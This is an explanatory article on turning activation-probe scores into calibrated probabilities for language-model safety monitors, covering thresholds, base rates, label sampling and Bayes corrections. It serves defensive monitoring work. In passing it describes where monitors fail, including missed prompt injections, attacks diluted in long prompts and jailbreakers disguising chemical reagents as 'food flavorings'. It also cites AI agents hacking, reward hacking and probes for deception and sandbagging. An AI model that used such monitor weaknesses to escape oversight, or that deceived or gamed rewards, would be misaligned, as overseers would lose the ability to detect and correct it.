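# Turning activation probe scores into calibrated probabilities for runtime safety monitors

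## What a probe score is and what a monitor does with it

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state and returns a score for one property of the text, such as whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. Companies that serve language models to the public use probes as runtime monitors. The probe scores each exchange while the model is still working on it, and a high score can trigger a refusal, a closer check by another system or a review by a person. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, call probes "a standard tool" for monitoring language models in real time. The score usually lies between 0 and 1, like a probability, but an operator needs to calibrate it before treating it as one.

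### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 80 layers, an activation has 8,192 entries. Nobody assigns meanings to the entries, but texts that share a property often have activations that lie in roughly the same direction. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), early probing studies tested whether a layer's activations contained linguistic information, such as syntactic categories or sentence length. Safety probes test whether activations contain information about harm.

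The simplest kind is the linear probe, which Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2016. It multiplies each entry of the activation x by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

s = w·x + b

The result s is the score. An exchange has many tokens and therefore many activations, so the designer must also choose how to combine them. Wu and Wei's simpler probe uses only the last token of the prompt. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of combining tokens, including the mean, the maximum and a weighted average with learned weights. The weighted averages and the plain mean did best.

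The probe applies the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), to turn the score s into a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a score of −4 becomes 0.02. The score is the log-odds of the output p, ln(p/(1−p)), so each extra unit of score multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. Outputs near 1 are easier to distinguish on the log-odds scale, where 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to scores of 4.6 and 6.9.

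Training uses labeled examples to find the w and b that minimize the average loss, which is −ln σ(s) for a harmful example and −ln(1 − σ(s)) for a harmless one. Giving a harmful example 0.5 results in a loss of 0.69, and giving it 0.01 results in a loss of 4.6, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The expected loss is lowest when the output equals the actual frequency of harm among similar examples. This is why the output can be treated as a probability, though it reflects the frequency of harm in the training data.

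### Why developers use probes

Probes are attractive mainly because they add little computation. The model already computes its activations to answer the user, so the probe adds only its own arithmetic. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that Llama-3.3-70B takes about 140 billion operations per token, while a probe that averages over tokens takes about 8,000. They found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the computation. Having a second model read everything can be very expensive. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), whose work contributed to Google's deployed monitors, note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a monitor as capable as the monitored model could double the cost. Copying the activations out of the model also adds little delay. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) measured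 no detectable delay for a single request to a 7-billion-parameter model and a 0.067% delay for a batch of eight.

### Feature activations are a different kind of number

Some monitors start instead from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and can approximately rebuild the activation from that list. Each number, called a feature activation, is the strength of one learned direction. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) computes the list as f = ReLU(W·z + b), where z is the rescaled activation and ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

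This formula looks a lot like the one for a probe, but the training is different. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations accurately using few active features, without any labels for harm. An engineer may later notice that a feature activates strongly on texts about malware, but an activation of 3.2 is not the log-odds of anything. Its scale is an arbitrary result of training, and it cannot go below zero however harmless the text is.

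One remedy is to train a probe on the features. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides each feature by its typical size and fits a logistic regression to the scaled features, using 900 harmful and 900 benign prompts. The resulting score is again on the log-odds scale and has the same strengths and defects as any other probe score.

### From a score to an alarm

A monitor needs a threshold. In Kramár and colleagues' set-up, if the probe's output is above the threshold, the system can run a countermeasure instead of simply continuing to generate. Two rates describe how a threshold performs. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases the monitor flags, and one minus the TPR is the miss rate. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases it flags.

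Consider an invented service that handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its operator has trained a probe on a set of examples in which half are harmful, and is weighing two thresholds. Threshold A has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. Threshold B is stricter, with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 0.05%. Suppose the operator tries threshold A on 20,000 fresh labelled exchanges, again half of them harmful. The counts, invented like the rest, would be:

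| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The TPR comes from the top row (9,000 of 10,000) and the FPR from the bottom row (100 of 10,000). Precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, comes from the first column (9,000 of 9,100, or 98.9%). At threshold B the same column would hold 6,000 and 5. Because the TPR and the FPR each use a single row, they stay the same if the operator adds more harmless exchanges of the same kind, but precision falls. It is far lower in the service's live traffic, where harm is rare.

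Researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to evaluate a probe without choosing a threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

### Ranking, threshold setting and calibration

A probe can be useful in three ways. It can rank harmful exchanges above harmless ones, which is what AUROC measures. It can have a threshold that produces a chosen flag rate or false positive rate. Or it can report calibrated probabilities, meaning that 5% of the exchanges it scores at 5% are harmful. People often confuse these, partly because "calibration" is also a common word for setting a threshold, which doesn't turn a score into a probability. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*,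 the "calibrated" threshold is a cut-off chosen to flag at most 5% of benign prompts, and *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) recommends "calibrating a single threshold".

A probe can rank cases well without being calibrated. Multiplying every score by three leaves the order of the cases unchanged, and so the AUROC, but it raises the output for an exchange with a score of 1 from 0.73 to 0.95. At most one of those probabilities can be right. Wu and Wei's scaling laws, which predict a probe's error from the size of the model and the number of labels, define error as 1 − AUROC, so they forecast ranking but not the other two properties.

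A probe can rank cases fairly well and still be poorly calibrated. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on four open models to tell correct medical statements from incorrect ones. On statements in the style of the training set, the AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.80. But across all the models and writing styles tested, the probes' outputs differed from the observed frequencies by 34 percentage points on average. McKenzie and colleagues' probes ranked cases better, with a mean AUROC above 0.91, but were still poorly calibrated on some datasets. They wanted to send the cases where the probe was least certain to a stronger model. With a calibrated probe, those would be the cases scored near 0.5, but theirs was not calibrated, so they used the cases nearest the median score instead.

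Good ranking also does not guarantee a useful threshold. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at an FPR of 1%. Gao tested a probe on AgentDojo, a test bed for attacks that hide instructions in the data an AI agent reads. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92 at predicting whether the agent would carry out the hidden instruction. But with a threshold set on separate cases to keep false alarms within 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did so. Two other monitors, with thresholds set for at most 10% false alarms, had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. The AUROC alone could not have revealed the probe's failure, though the test was small and the figures are not strictly comparable, because the AUROC counts single attempts while the alarm rates count cases of up to ten attempts.

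AUROC and detection rate can move in opposite directions. Gao retrained a different probe, one that predicts refusals, to concentrate on the region of few false alarms. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, while its detection rate at the 10% setting rose from 78% to 81%. This result was exploratory, and the same method aimed at the 5% setting made detection worse.

A probe can have the other properties without ranking exchanges well. If it assigns scores at random and the threshold is set at the top 1% of harmless scores, the FPR is 1% as intended, but the TPR is also 1%. If it outputs 0.0001 for every exchange in the invented service, it is perfectly calibrated, since 100 in 1,000,000 are harmful, but useless for finding the harmful ones.

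*PRISM* (Koyun, 2026) compared linear probes on eight image models for pathology. With very few labels, one model's probe had the worst AUROC but the best calibration on three of six datasets. On one of these three, it put 92% of the test images in a single class. Koyun explains its good calibration by saying that "it commits to almost nothing".

### Why the sigmoid output is not yet a probability

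The training loss ties the probe's output to frequencies in the training data, and half of the invented service's training data is harmful. An exchange that scores 0 is therefore equally likely to come from either half, so "50%" describes it fairly within that set, but live traffic isn't split evenly. Balanced training sets are normal. Wu and Wei built their datasets from matched pairs, one harmful and one harmless, and Mishra and colleagues paired each correct statement with an incorrect one. Even a training set with natural proportions may not help, because fitting software can reweight the examples so that both classes count equally. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) uses this option.

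The training examples are also often artificial. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write their training set, then removed the examples it gave a middling stakes rating or rated with low confidence. This makes the labels cleaner, but real users send many borderline messages, and there is little reason to expect sensible scores for them from a probe trained without them. What a score means also appears to depend on the length of the prompt. Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe on short prompts and averaged its score over tokens. It missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in very long ones, where a few harmful sentences hardly change the average.

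Fitting a probe can also make it over-confident. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved that plain logistic regression tends to be over-confident, for instance giving 90% to cases that are positive 80% of the time. This holds even when the model has the correct form and the data are plentiful, and the effect is roughly proportional to the number of weights divided by the number of examples. Probes often have many weights. Mishra and colleagues trained on 800 statements, while a last-token probe on Qwen2.5-7B, one of their four models, has 3,584 weights. With more weights than examples, some w will almost always separate the training set perfectly. The loss then keeps falling as the weights grow in magnitude, and the outputs move towards 0 and 1 regardless of the real uncertainty.

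Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, stops this, but it doesn't by itself produce the right scale. In *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) studied a theoretical model and found that the classifier was over-confident under a weak penalty and under-confident under a strong one. They also compared two standard ways of choosing the penalty, which gave nearly the same test error but different calibration. So a developer who tunes a probe for accuracy may set the scale of its outputs more or less by accident. Koyun's experiments are consistent with this. Across five penalty strengths, the ranking of the eight models by AUROC stayed largely the same (a rank correlation of 0.82 with the default setting), but their ranking by calibration error had almost no correlation with the default ranking (0.02).

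Raw outputs can be close to calibrated. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), the outputs of two probes for machine-written text were within one percentage point of the observed frequencies, on average, on all four parts of a benchmark. But that figure depends on the benchmark's kinds of text and its share of machine-written examples. The operator of the invented service needs labelled exchanges that resemble its own traffic to find out how far off its probe is.

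## Defining the event and collecting labelled examples

Before labelling exchanges, the operator has to define what counts as harm, because the definition changes the probability the probe should output. Suppose users of the invented service ask for attack code 300 times a day, and the model refuses 200 of these requests and answers 100. Of the service's 1,000,000 daily exchanges, 0.03% are harmful if the event is a user asking for attack code, but only 0.01% are if the event is the model supplying it. The operator picks the second definition, which gives the service its 100 harmful exchanges a day.

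### The event, the moment and the alarm unit

Even a clear event needs a cut-off for what counts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and counted a reply as harmful if its score on a grading rubric was at least half that of a model without safeguards. With a stricter cut-off, fewer replies would count as harmful, and every probe score would correspond to a lower probability of harm.

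The moment of scoring matters because the probability of an event changes during the exchange. In the invented service, a request for attack code leads to attack code a third of the time, so a calibrated probe would give such requests an average probability of 33% when they arrive. The probability falls close to zero once the model has begun to refuse, and rises close to one once the model has written half the program. Each of these probabilities can be correct when the score is taken, but a map from scores to probabilities fitted on finished replies would be wrong for scores taken at the end of the prompt.

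Timing also affects how to count successful attacks. Cunningham and colleagues judged harm on the whole reply but counted an attack as stopped if the monitor flagged it at any point. They note that this method may underestimate the attackers' success, since an alarm near the end can come after most of the harmful text.

The alarm unit is the span of activity for which the operator counts one alarm, such as a token, an exchange (a user's message and the model's reply), a conversation or an agent's whole task. It has to contain enough text for a labeller to tell whether harm occurred. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, some attackers told the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so the reply looked harmless to anyone who hadn't read the prompt. Checking the whole exchange together, instead of checking prompts and replies separately, cut the rate of serious successful attacks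 by about half, from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 2 in 226,000, though both counts are small.

Gao's "Operational Validity Contract" lists eight choices to settle before testing a monitor, including the event, the moment and the unit. The right-hand column below shows how Gao filled it in for the AgentDojo test of hidden instructions.

| Field | What the operator fixes | AgentDojo test |
|---|---|---|
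| Target | The event to predict | The agent carries out the hidden instruction |
| Observability | What a rival monitor without access to activations can see at the same moment | All visible text up to and including the data with the instruction |
| Identity | What must not appear in both training and testing | The user's task |
| Timing | When the probe reads the activations | Just after the agent receives the data, before it acts |
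| Unit | What one alarm counts against | One case, attempted ten times |
| Comparator | The rival monitor | A word-frequency classifier with details of the tools and forecasts from a larger model |
| Calibration | The separate cases and the rule that set the threshold | The highest-scoring safe attempt in each of 100 other cases |
| Cost | Delay, memory, reviewers' time and losses from wrong interventions | False alarms weighed against detections, with no measure of the cost of reviewing or blocking |

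If any field changes, the earlier results carry over only if the operator has grounds for assuming so.

The list includes a text monitor as a comparator because the model computes its activations from the text, so an ideal reader of the same text could work out everything they contain. A probe is therefore worth using only if it is cheaper to run or performs better than a realistic text monitor. During training on AgentDojo, the text monitor ranked attempts slightly better than the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.902 against 0.892.

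The identity field helps prevent testing a probe on requests it was trained on. In a public data set for predicting refusals, Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training set. In this case, removing the duplicates changed the probe's AUROC only slightly, from 0.934 on all the test requests to 0.942 on the remaining 762.

The unit also determines how much evidence a test contains. Gao's test of a web-browsing agent produced 2,237 scored moments from 173 runs, but the safe runs came from only 28 independent task templates. Moments from the same template resemble each other, so the effective sample size for estimating false alarms was much closer to 28 than to 2,237.

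### How false alarms add up

A small FPR per exchange can become a large one per conversation. Suppose a harmless conversation gives the monitor n opportunities to raise a false alarm, each with probability p. If the opportunities are independent, the chance of no alarm at all is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 5%, this is 22.6% for five opportunities, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty.

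Opportunities for an alarm are rarely independent in practice, but the chance of at least one alarm in a conversation still has limits. If each of n opportunities has probability p of an alarm, the chance is at least p and at most n times p. It equals p if the alarms always occur together, and n times p only if no two alarms ever occur in the same conversation. Ten opportunities at 5% therefore give a rate between 5% and 50%. Successive exchanges in a conversation share much of their text, so their alarms will tend to cluster, and the true rate is probably below the 40.1% expected under independence. Measuring how far below requires counting the conversations that contain at least one alarm.

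In the invented service, threshold A has an FPR of 1% per exchange. If harmless conversations have ten exchanges each, between 1% and 10% of them will have a false alarm, or 9.6% if false alarms are independent across exchanges. An operator who wants false alarms in at most 5% of these conversations could set the threshold to give an FPR of 0.5% per exchange, which meets that limit however the false alarms are correlated. Assuming independence would allow an FPR of 0.51%, so 0.5% is only slightly stricter than necessary unless false alarms are strongly clustered.

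Detections add up in the same way, since a user who makes several harmful requests gives the monitor several chances to detect one. A unit with several attempts can also be both harmful and harmless. Of Gao's 82 AgentDojo cases, 75 had at least one safe attempt, 38 had at least one unsafe attempt and 31 had both. A case with both can produce a false alarm on one attempt and a correct detection on another. Gao's two rates are therefore not the FPR and TPR of a monitor that classifies whole cases as safe or unsafe.

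### Turning token scores into one score

The same arithmetic applies within an exchange, where every token has its own score. A monitor that raises an alarm when any token passes the threshold is using the exchange's maximum token score. If 0.01% of harmless tokens pass, independently of one another, a harmless exchange of 1,000 tokens has a 9.5% chance of raising an alarm.

Kramár and colleagues compared the maximum with the plain mean and several other rules. An attention-weighted average uses weights that the probe learns to compute from the activations. A rolling mean averages the scores in each run of, say, ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result. A moving average is updated at each token by E_j = α·s_j + (1 − α)·E_(j−1), where s_j is the new token's score and α is 0.5 in their tests. The exchange's score is the highest value of E.

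In this invented example, two exchanges have 100 tokens each, and most tokens score −3. The harmful exchange has a run of ten tokens that score 4, and the harmless one has a single token that scores 4. We assume the attention-weighted average gives high-scoring tokens nine times the weight of the others.

| Rule | Harmful exchange | Harmless exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −2.3 | −2.9 |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.5 | −2.4 |
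| Highest rolling mean of ten tokens | 4.0 | −2.3 |
| Highest moving average | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | 4.0 | 4.0 |

After the sigmoid, the same token scores give the harmful exchange 9%, 62% or 98%, depending on the rule. Each rule therefore needs its own map from scores to probabilities and its own threshold. The rolling mean separates the two exchanges best here because the harmful run happens to be ten tokens long.

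Setting a separate threshold for each rule is not enough if the labelled examples leave out some kinds of traffic. Kramár and colleagues tested linear probes with two rules for combining token scores, the mean and the highest moving average, and chose a threshold for each on the same validation data. On ordinary coding prompts, the false positive rate was 1.05% for the mean and 1.01% for the moving average. On harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, which the validation data did not include, it rose to 8% for the mean and 75% for the moving average. However, the moving average missed only 5% of multi-turn attacks, while the mean missed 63%.

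A probe that averages over a whole response can also pick up the text's format instead of its content. The LessWrong post *a deception probe result changed when i averaged different* reports that deception probes using this kind of averaging ranked deceptive answers below honest ones on five models, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273. The author suspects that format was the cause, because the role-playing data was free-form dialogue and the test data was structured multiple-choice answers. This is one person's experiment, and the explanation is tentative.

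### Labels for replies that are still being written

A monitor that can stop a reply partway has to score each token as it appears, but labellers usually judge the finished exchange. Cunningham and colleagues describe the problem this creates in training when two exchanges begin with the same harmless text and only one turns harmful. If every token inherits the label of its exchange, the shared opening is labelled harmful in one and harmless in the other. The training loss there is −ln p − ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5, so the probe learns to give the opening a 50% probability of harm even though nothing harmful has happened yet.

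A score of 50% is a correct forecast, because half of the training exchanges with that opening end in harm. But a system that blocks replies needs a score for whether harm has appeared so far. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways to produce such a score.

They first smoothed the scores by replacing each token's score with the mean of the last 16. One stray token with a score of 8 among fifteen with −2 then gives −1.4, so an isolated spike no longer looks like harm. They then weighted the loss at each position t by

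w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_k/τ)

where z_t is the smoothed score, the sum runs over all positions k in the exchange, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Positions that the probe considers harmless get almost no weight.

Suppose a harmful exchange opens with 100 harmless positions that score −4, followed by ten harmful positions that score 4. The plain average loss is 3.65, almost all of it from the opening, so training would push the opening's scores up. The weighted loss is 0.03, so training can leave the opening at −4. Suppose instead that a harmless exchange has 109 positions at −4 and one at 4. The plain average loss is 0.05, but the weighted loss is 3.88, because nearly all the weight falls on the one false alarm. This heavy penalty suits a system in which a single flag blocks the rest of the reply.

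Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to break the safeguards. Fewer attacks succeeded with one of the two changes than with neither, and using both worked best. The full probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks at a threshold where it refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations from a public dataset.

Unlike an ordinary loss, the weighted loss doesn't reward outputs that match the observed frequencies, so the operator has even less reason to read the sigmoid output as a probability. In use, Cunningham and colleagues also replaced the 16-token mean with a moving average, which needs only one stored number. An operator who does this should fit the map on moving-average scores, since the live system will produce those. Because the system acts the first time the running score crosses the threshold, the operator should pair each exchange's label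 with the highest running score in that exchange.

### Choosing which exchanges to label

The easiest exchanges to label are the ones the monitor has already flagged, since reviewers may be reading them anyway. In the invented service, threshold A flags 10,089 exchanges a day, of which 90 are harmful. Labelling only these gives the operator no labels for the other 989,911, which include the ten harmful exchanges that the probe missed. If the operator treats everything unflagged as harmless, the TPR appears to be 100% instead of 90%. The map also has no examples below the threshold, so any probability it gives there is a guess.

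Choosing examples by score alone does not distort the map from scores to probabilities at scores that have labelled examples. If the operator labels a random half of the exchanges with a score of 2, the share of harmful ones among them should be about the same as among all exchanges with that score. The map becomes distorted when the choice also depends on something else related to harm. For example, if the operator adds exchanges that other users or security firms have reported, the fitted probability at a score of −2 will be too high, because reported exchanges with that score are much more likely to be harmful than typical ones.

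To estimate the misses, the operator has to label a random sample of unflagged exchanges. A 5% sample of the invented service's unflagged traffic is about 49,500 exchanges a day and includes a harmful one about every two days, so most days' samples contain none. If a share q of the unflagged exchanges is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − q)^n, or roughly e^(−nq), which falls to 5% when nq is about 3. So after finding no harm in n exchanges, the operator can say with 95% confidence only that the harmful share is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For the invented service, one day's sample with no harmful exchanges gives an upper limit of about 60 misses a day, six times the true number. Twenty days of such samples would lower the limit to 3 a day.

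At least one large developer appears to use random checks of this kind. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company's internal monitoring starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer and two more automated layers. The news site Gigazine reported that OpenAI also forwards a random 5% of unflagged activity. Sampling before the probe's decision takes effect can also reveal kinds of harm the probe was never trained on.

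### Sampling by score and correcting with weights

Missed harm is usually more common just below the threshold than far below it, so the operator can find more of it with stratified sampling, which here means dividing the traffic into score bands and sampling the higher bands more heavily. Suppose the 50,000 highest-scoring unflagged exchanges in the invented service contain eight of the ten misses, and the remaining 939,911 contain two. The operator labels a third of the upper band and a thirtieth of the lower one. This takes about 48,000 labels, slightly fewer than the 5% sample, but finds 2.7 harmful exchanges a day instead of 0.5.

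The raw count now over-represents the upper band, so the operator weights each labelled exchange by one divided by its chance of selection (an inverse-probability weight). A harmful exchange from the upper band counts as 3 and one from the lower band counts as 30. The estimate therefore averages (8/3 × 3) + (2/30 × 30) = 10 misses a day, which is the true number. The standard error of one day's estimate, meaning its typical distance from the truth, falls from about 14 with the 5% sample to about 9.

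Sampling the upper band more heavily can go too far. If the operator labels 80% of the upper band and 1% of the lower one, the number of harmful exchanges found rises to 6.4 a day, but the standard error goes back up to 14. On the rare day when the sample catches a miss in the lower band, that one exchange counts as 100 because the operator labels only 1% of that band. The design that finds the most training examples can therefore be poor for estimating how many harmful exchanges the probe misses.

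The operator should use the same weights when fitting the map. Suppose it labels all 10,089 flagged exchanges and 5% of the unflagged ones. About 0.15% of this labelled set is harmful, fifteen times the true share of 0.01%. Giving flagged exchanges a weight of 1 and unflagged ones a weight of 20 corrects this, because the weighted set represents 1,000,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful. Weighting cannot correct for exchanges that had no chance of selection. If the operator skips a language or a group of customers, the labelled set contains no information about them.

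### Errors in the labels

Labelling 49,500 exchanges a day at one minute each would take about 100 people working full time, so operators are likely to use AI judges for most of it. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an extreme case. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated a hack by a swarm of AI agents that had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR relied on AI to read them, which cost about $400,000, and was still unsure whether its account was accurate.

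AI judges can catch nearly all harmful behavior and still produce poor labels. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports on a study in which GPT-5 caught 98% of reward hacking, where an agent games the measure of success instead of doing the task. But there were 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 60% of the "harmful" labels would be wrong.

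The problem is worse in a random sample of unflagged traffic, because almost all of it is harmless. Suppose the invented service's judge correctly labels 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly labels only 0.1% of harmless ones as harmful. In the daily sample of 49,500, it would produce about 50 false labels and find half a real case on average. Scaled up to all unflagged traffic, this suggests about 1,000 misses a day instead of ten. A map fitted to these labels would also be wrong, because the judge labels a share 0.95p + 0.001(1 − p) of exchanges as harmful when the true probability of harm is p. That share never falls below 0.1%, even when p is zero.

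To get a useful estimate of p from this equation, an operator would need to know the judge's error rates extremely precisely. If the judge's false-positive rate were 0.101% instead of 0.1%, the estimate would shift by about ten misses a day, as much as the quantity being estimated. Measuring the rate that precisely would take about ten million labelled harmless exchanges. It is far easier to have people check the 50 or so exchanges that the judge labels as harmful each day. That removes most of the false labels, and the remaining error, the 5% of harmful exchanges that the judge misses, is small by comparison. The operator still has to measure that 5% on known harmful exchanges, preferably ones the probe missed, since the judge may tend to miss the same ones.

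Label errors also limit how accurately a test can measure a monitor. All of Kramár and colleagues' monitors missed some of the known jailbreaks in the test set, and they suspect that wrong labels account for some of the poor results. If 1% of the examples labelled as attacks are really harmless, a perfect monitor will appear to miss 1% of attacks. Automatically rewriting an attack can cause this error, because the new version may no longer ask for anything harmful. When Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attacks as stories, they used an AI to check that the model's response was still harmful.

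Some developers train the probe on another model's judgements. Cunningham and colleagues replaced yes-or-no labels with a larger classifier's probabilities and found that performance was similar. A probe trained this way learns to imitate those probabilities, so if the classifier is over-confident, the probe is likely to be too. The operator still needs independent labels to calibrate the probe.

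### Examples written by other models

Harmful exchanges are rare, so developers often have a model write examples. This text may differ from what the monitored model would write. The monitored model's activations, which the probe takes as input, may also depend on whether the model is generating the text or only reading it. Researchers call examples "on-policy" if the monitored model generated them and "off-policy" if they came from elsewhere.

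*The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch et al., 2025) compared off-policy examples with three kinds of on-policy example, in which the model showed the behaviour naturally, had an incentive to show it, or was prompted to show it. Probes for behaviours evident in the text generalised well. Probes for deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) were much more likely to fail when the subject matter changed. A plausible reason is that the same sentence can be a lie or an honest mistake, and an example written by another model may not reproduce whatever internal state goes with lying.

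McKenzie and colleagues' probes, trained on GPT-4o's text, fit this pattern. They ranked real conversations well, but whether a conversation is high-stakes is usually clear from its words. Attack code is also visible in the text, so the operator of the invented service can reasonably train its probe on synthetic examples, though it should still fit the map on labelled exchanges from its own traffic. For deception and similar behaviours, where live examples are hard to find and label, Kirch and colleagues suggest predicting whether a probe will fail in use by testing it on cases in which the monitored model had an incentive to misbehave.

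## Why a high score can still mean a low probability

In the invented service, threshold A had a precision of 98.9% on the half-harmful test set. In live traffic its precision is 0.9%, because it raises 90 true alarms a day and also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless exchanges, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Threshold B raises 60 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so its precision is 10.7%. The probe's detection and false-alarm rates are the same as in the test, but precision is lower because harmless exchanges now outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1.

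### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. Let H mean that an exchange is harmful and F that the monitor flags it. Then

P(H | F) = P(H) × P(F | H) / P(F)

where P(F | H) is the probability of a flag if the exchange is harmful. The formula for a harmless exchange also divides by P(F), so dividing the first formula by the second removes that term:

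P(H | F) / P(not H | F) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(F | H) / P(F | not H)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds come from the base rate, the share of live traffic that is harmful. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is among harmful exchanges than among harmless ones. When the evidence is a flag from the monitor, this ratio is the true positive rate (TPR) divided by the false positive rate (FPR).

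Threshold A has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.01 = 90. In the balanced test set, the prior odds are 1 to 1, so a flag raises them to 90 to 1, a probability of 98.9%. In live traffic, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999, so the same flag raises them to 90 to 9,999, a probability of 0.9%. Threshold B has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.0005 = 1,200, so a flag in live traffic raises the odds to 1,200 to 9,999, a probability of 10.7%.

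For half of all alarms to be real, the operator needs a likelihood ratio of 9,999. At a TPR of 90%, that requires an FPR of about 0.009%, or 90 false alarms a day. Halving threshold A's FPR would nearly double its precision, while catching all 100 harmful exchanges at its current FPR would raise precision only to 1.0%.

Precision is an average over all exchanges that score above the threshold. Each score has its own likelihood ratio, and if the probe ranks well, an exchange far above the threshold is much more likely to be harmful than one just above it.

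### Precision at different base rates

The next table applies the two invented thresholds to traffic with other base rates.

| Base rate | Precision at threshold A | Precision at threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% | 92.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 54.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.89% | 10.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.090% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0090% | 0.12% |

The TPR, FPR and AUROC are the same in every row, so a published precision means little without its base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict unethical behavior, assumes a base rate of 8%. It counts a monitor as informative if the monitor misses at most 25% of the unethical cases and has a precision of at least 70%. At a base rate of 8%, a precision of 70% requires a likelihood ratio of about 27. A monitor with that ratio would have a precision of 0.27% in the invented service. *Unknown Unknowns*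 (2026) tested language models as judges of hidden intentions in other models' output. It found that GPT-4.1's precision had already collapsed at a base rate of 5%, which is 500 times that of the invented service.

Since operators rarely know the base rate exactly, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. It also points out that precision computed from the test false-alarm rate can be too low, because testers often measure false alarms on deliberately difficult harmless cases, and ordinary traffic may produce fewer.

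One service can contain several populations with different base rates. *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?* (2015) gives the example of a prenatal test for chromosomal abnormalities, which affect about 1 pregnancy in 1,000 at age 20 and 1 in 38 at age 42. A positive result is right 2% of the time in the younger group and 34% of the time in the older one. Suppose that new accounts in the invented service send 10,000 of the daily exchanges and that 50 of these are harmful. If the TPR and FPR are the same for both new and other accounts, threshold A's overall precision of 0.9% is a poor estimate for either group, because its precision is 31% for new accounts and 0.45% for the rest.

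### Correcting the probe's own probabilities

The same rule converts the probe's output from the training set's base rate to the live one. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + ln(likelihood ratio)

In a training set that is half harmful, the prior odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0. If the probe is calibrated on such a set, its score s is therefore the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. To get the log-odds of harm in live traffic, the operator adds the live prior log-odds:

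s + ln(0.0001/0.9999) = s − 9.21

A reported probability of 99% corresponds to a log-odds score of 4.60. Subtracting 9.21 gives −4.61, a probability of about 1%. A reported 99.9% becomes 9%, and the reported probability has to reach 99.99% before harm is as likely as not.

More generally, for a training set with a harmful share t and live traffic with a base rate π, the correction is ln(π/(1 − π)) − ln(t/(1 − t)). If 10% of the training set were harmful, the operator of the invented service would subtract 7.01. In either case, the operator can make the change once, in the constant b of the probe's formula. Every score moves by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUROC don't change. If the operator also moves the threshold by that amount, the monitor flags the same exchanges as before.

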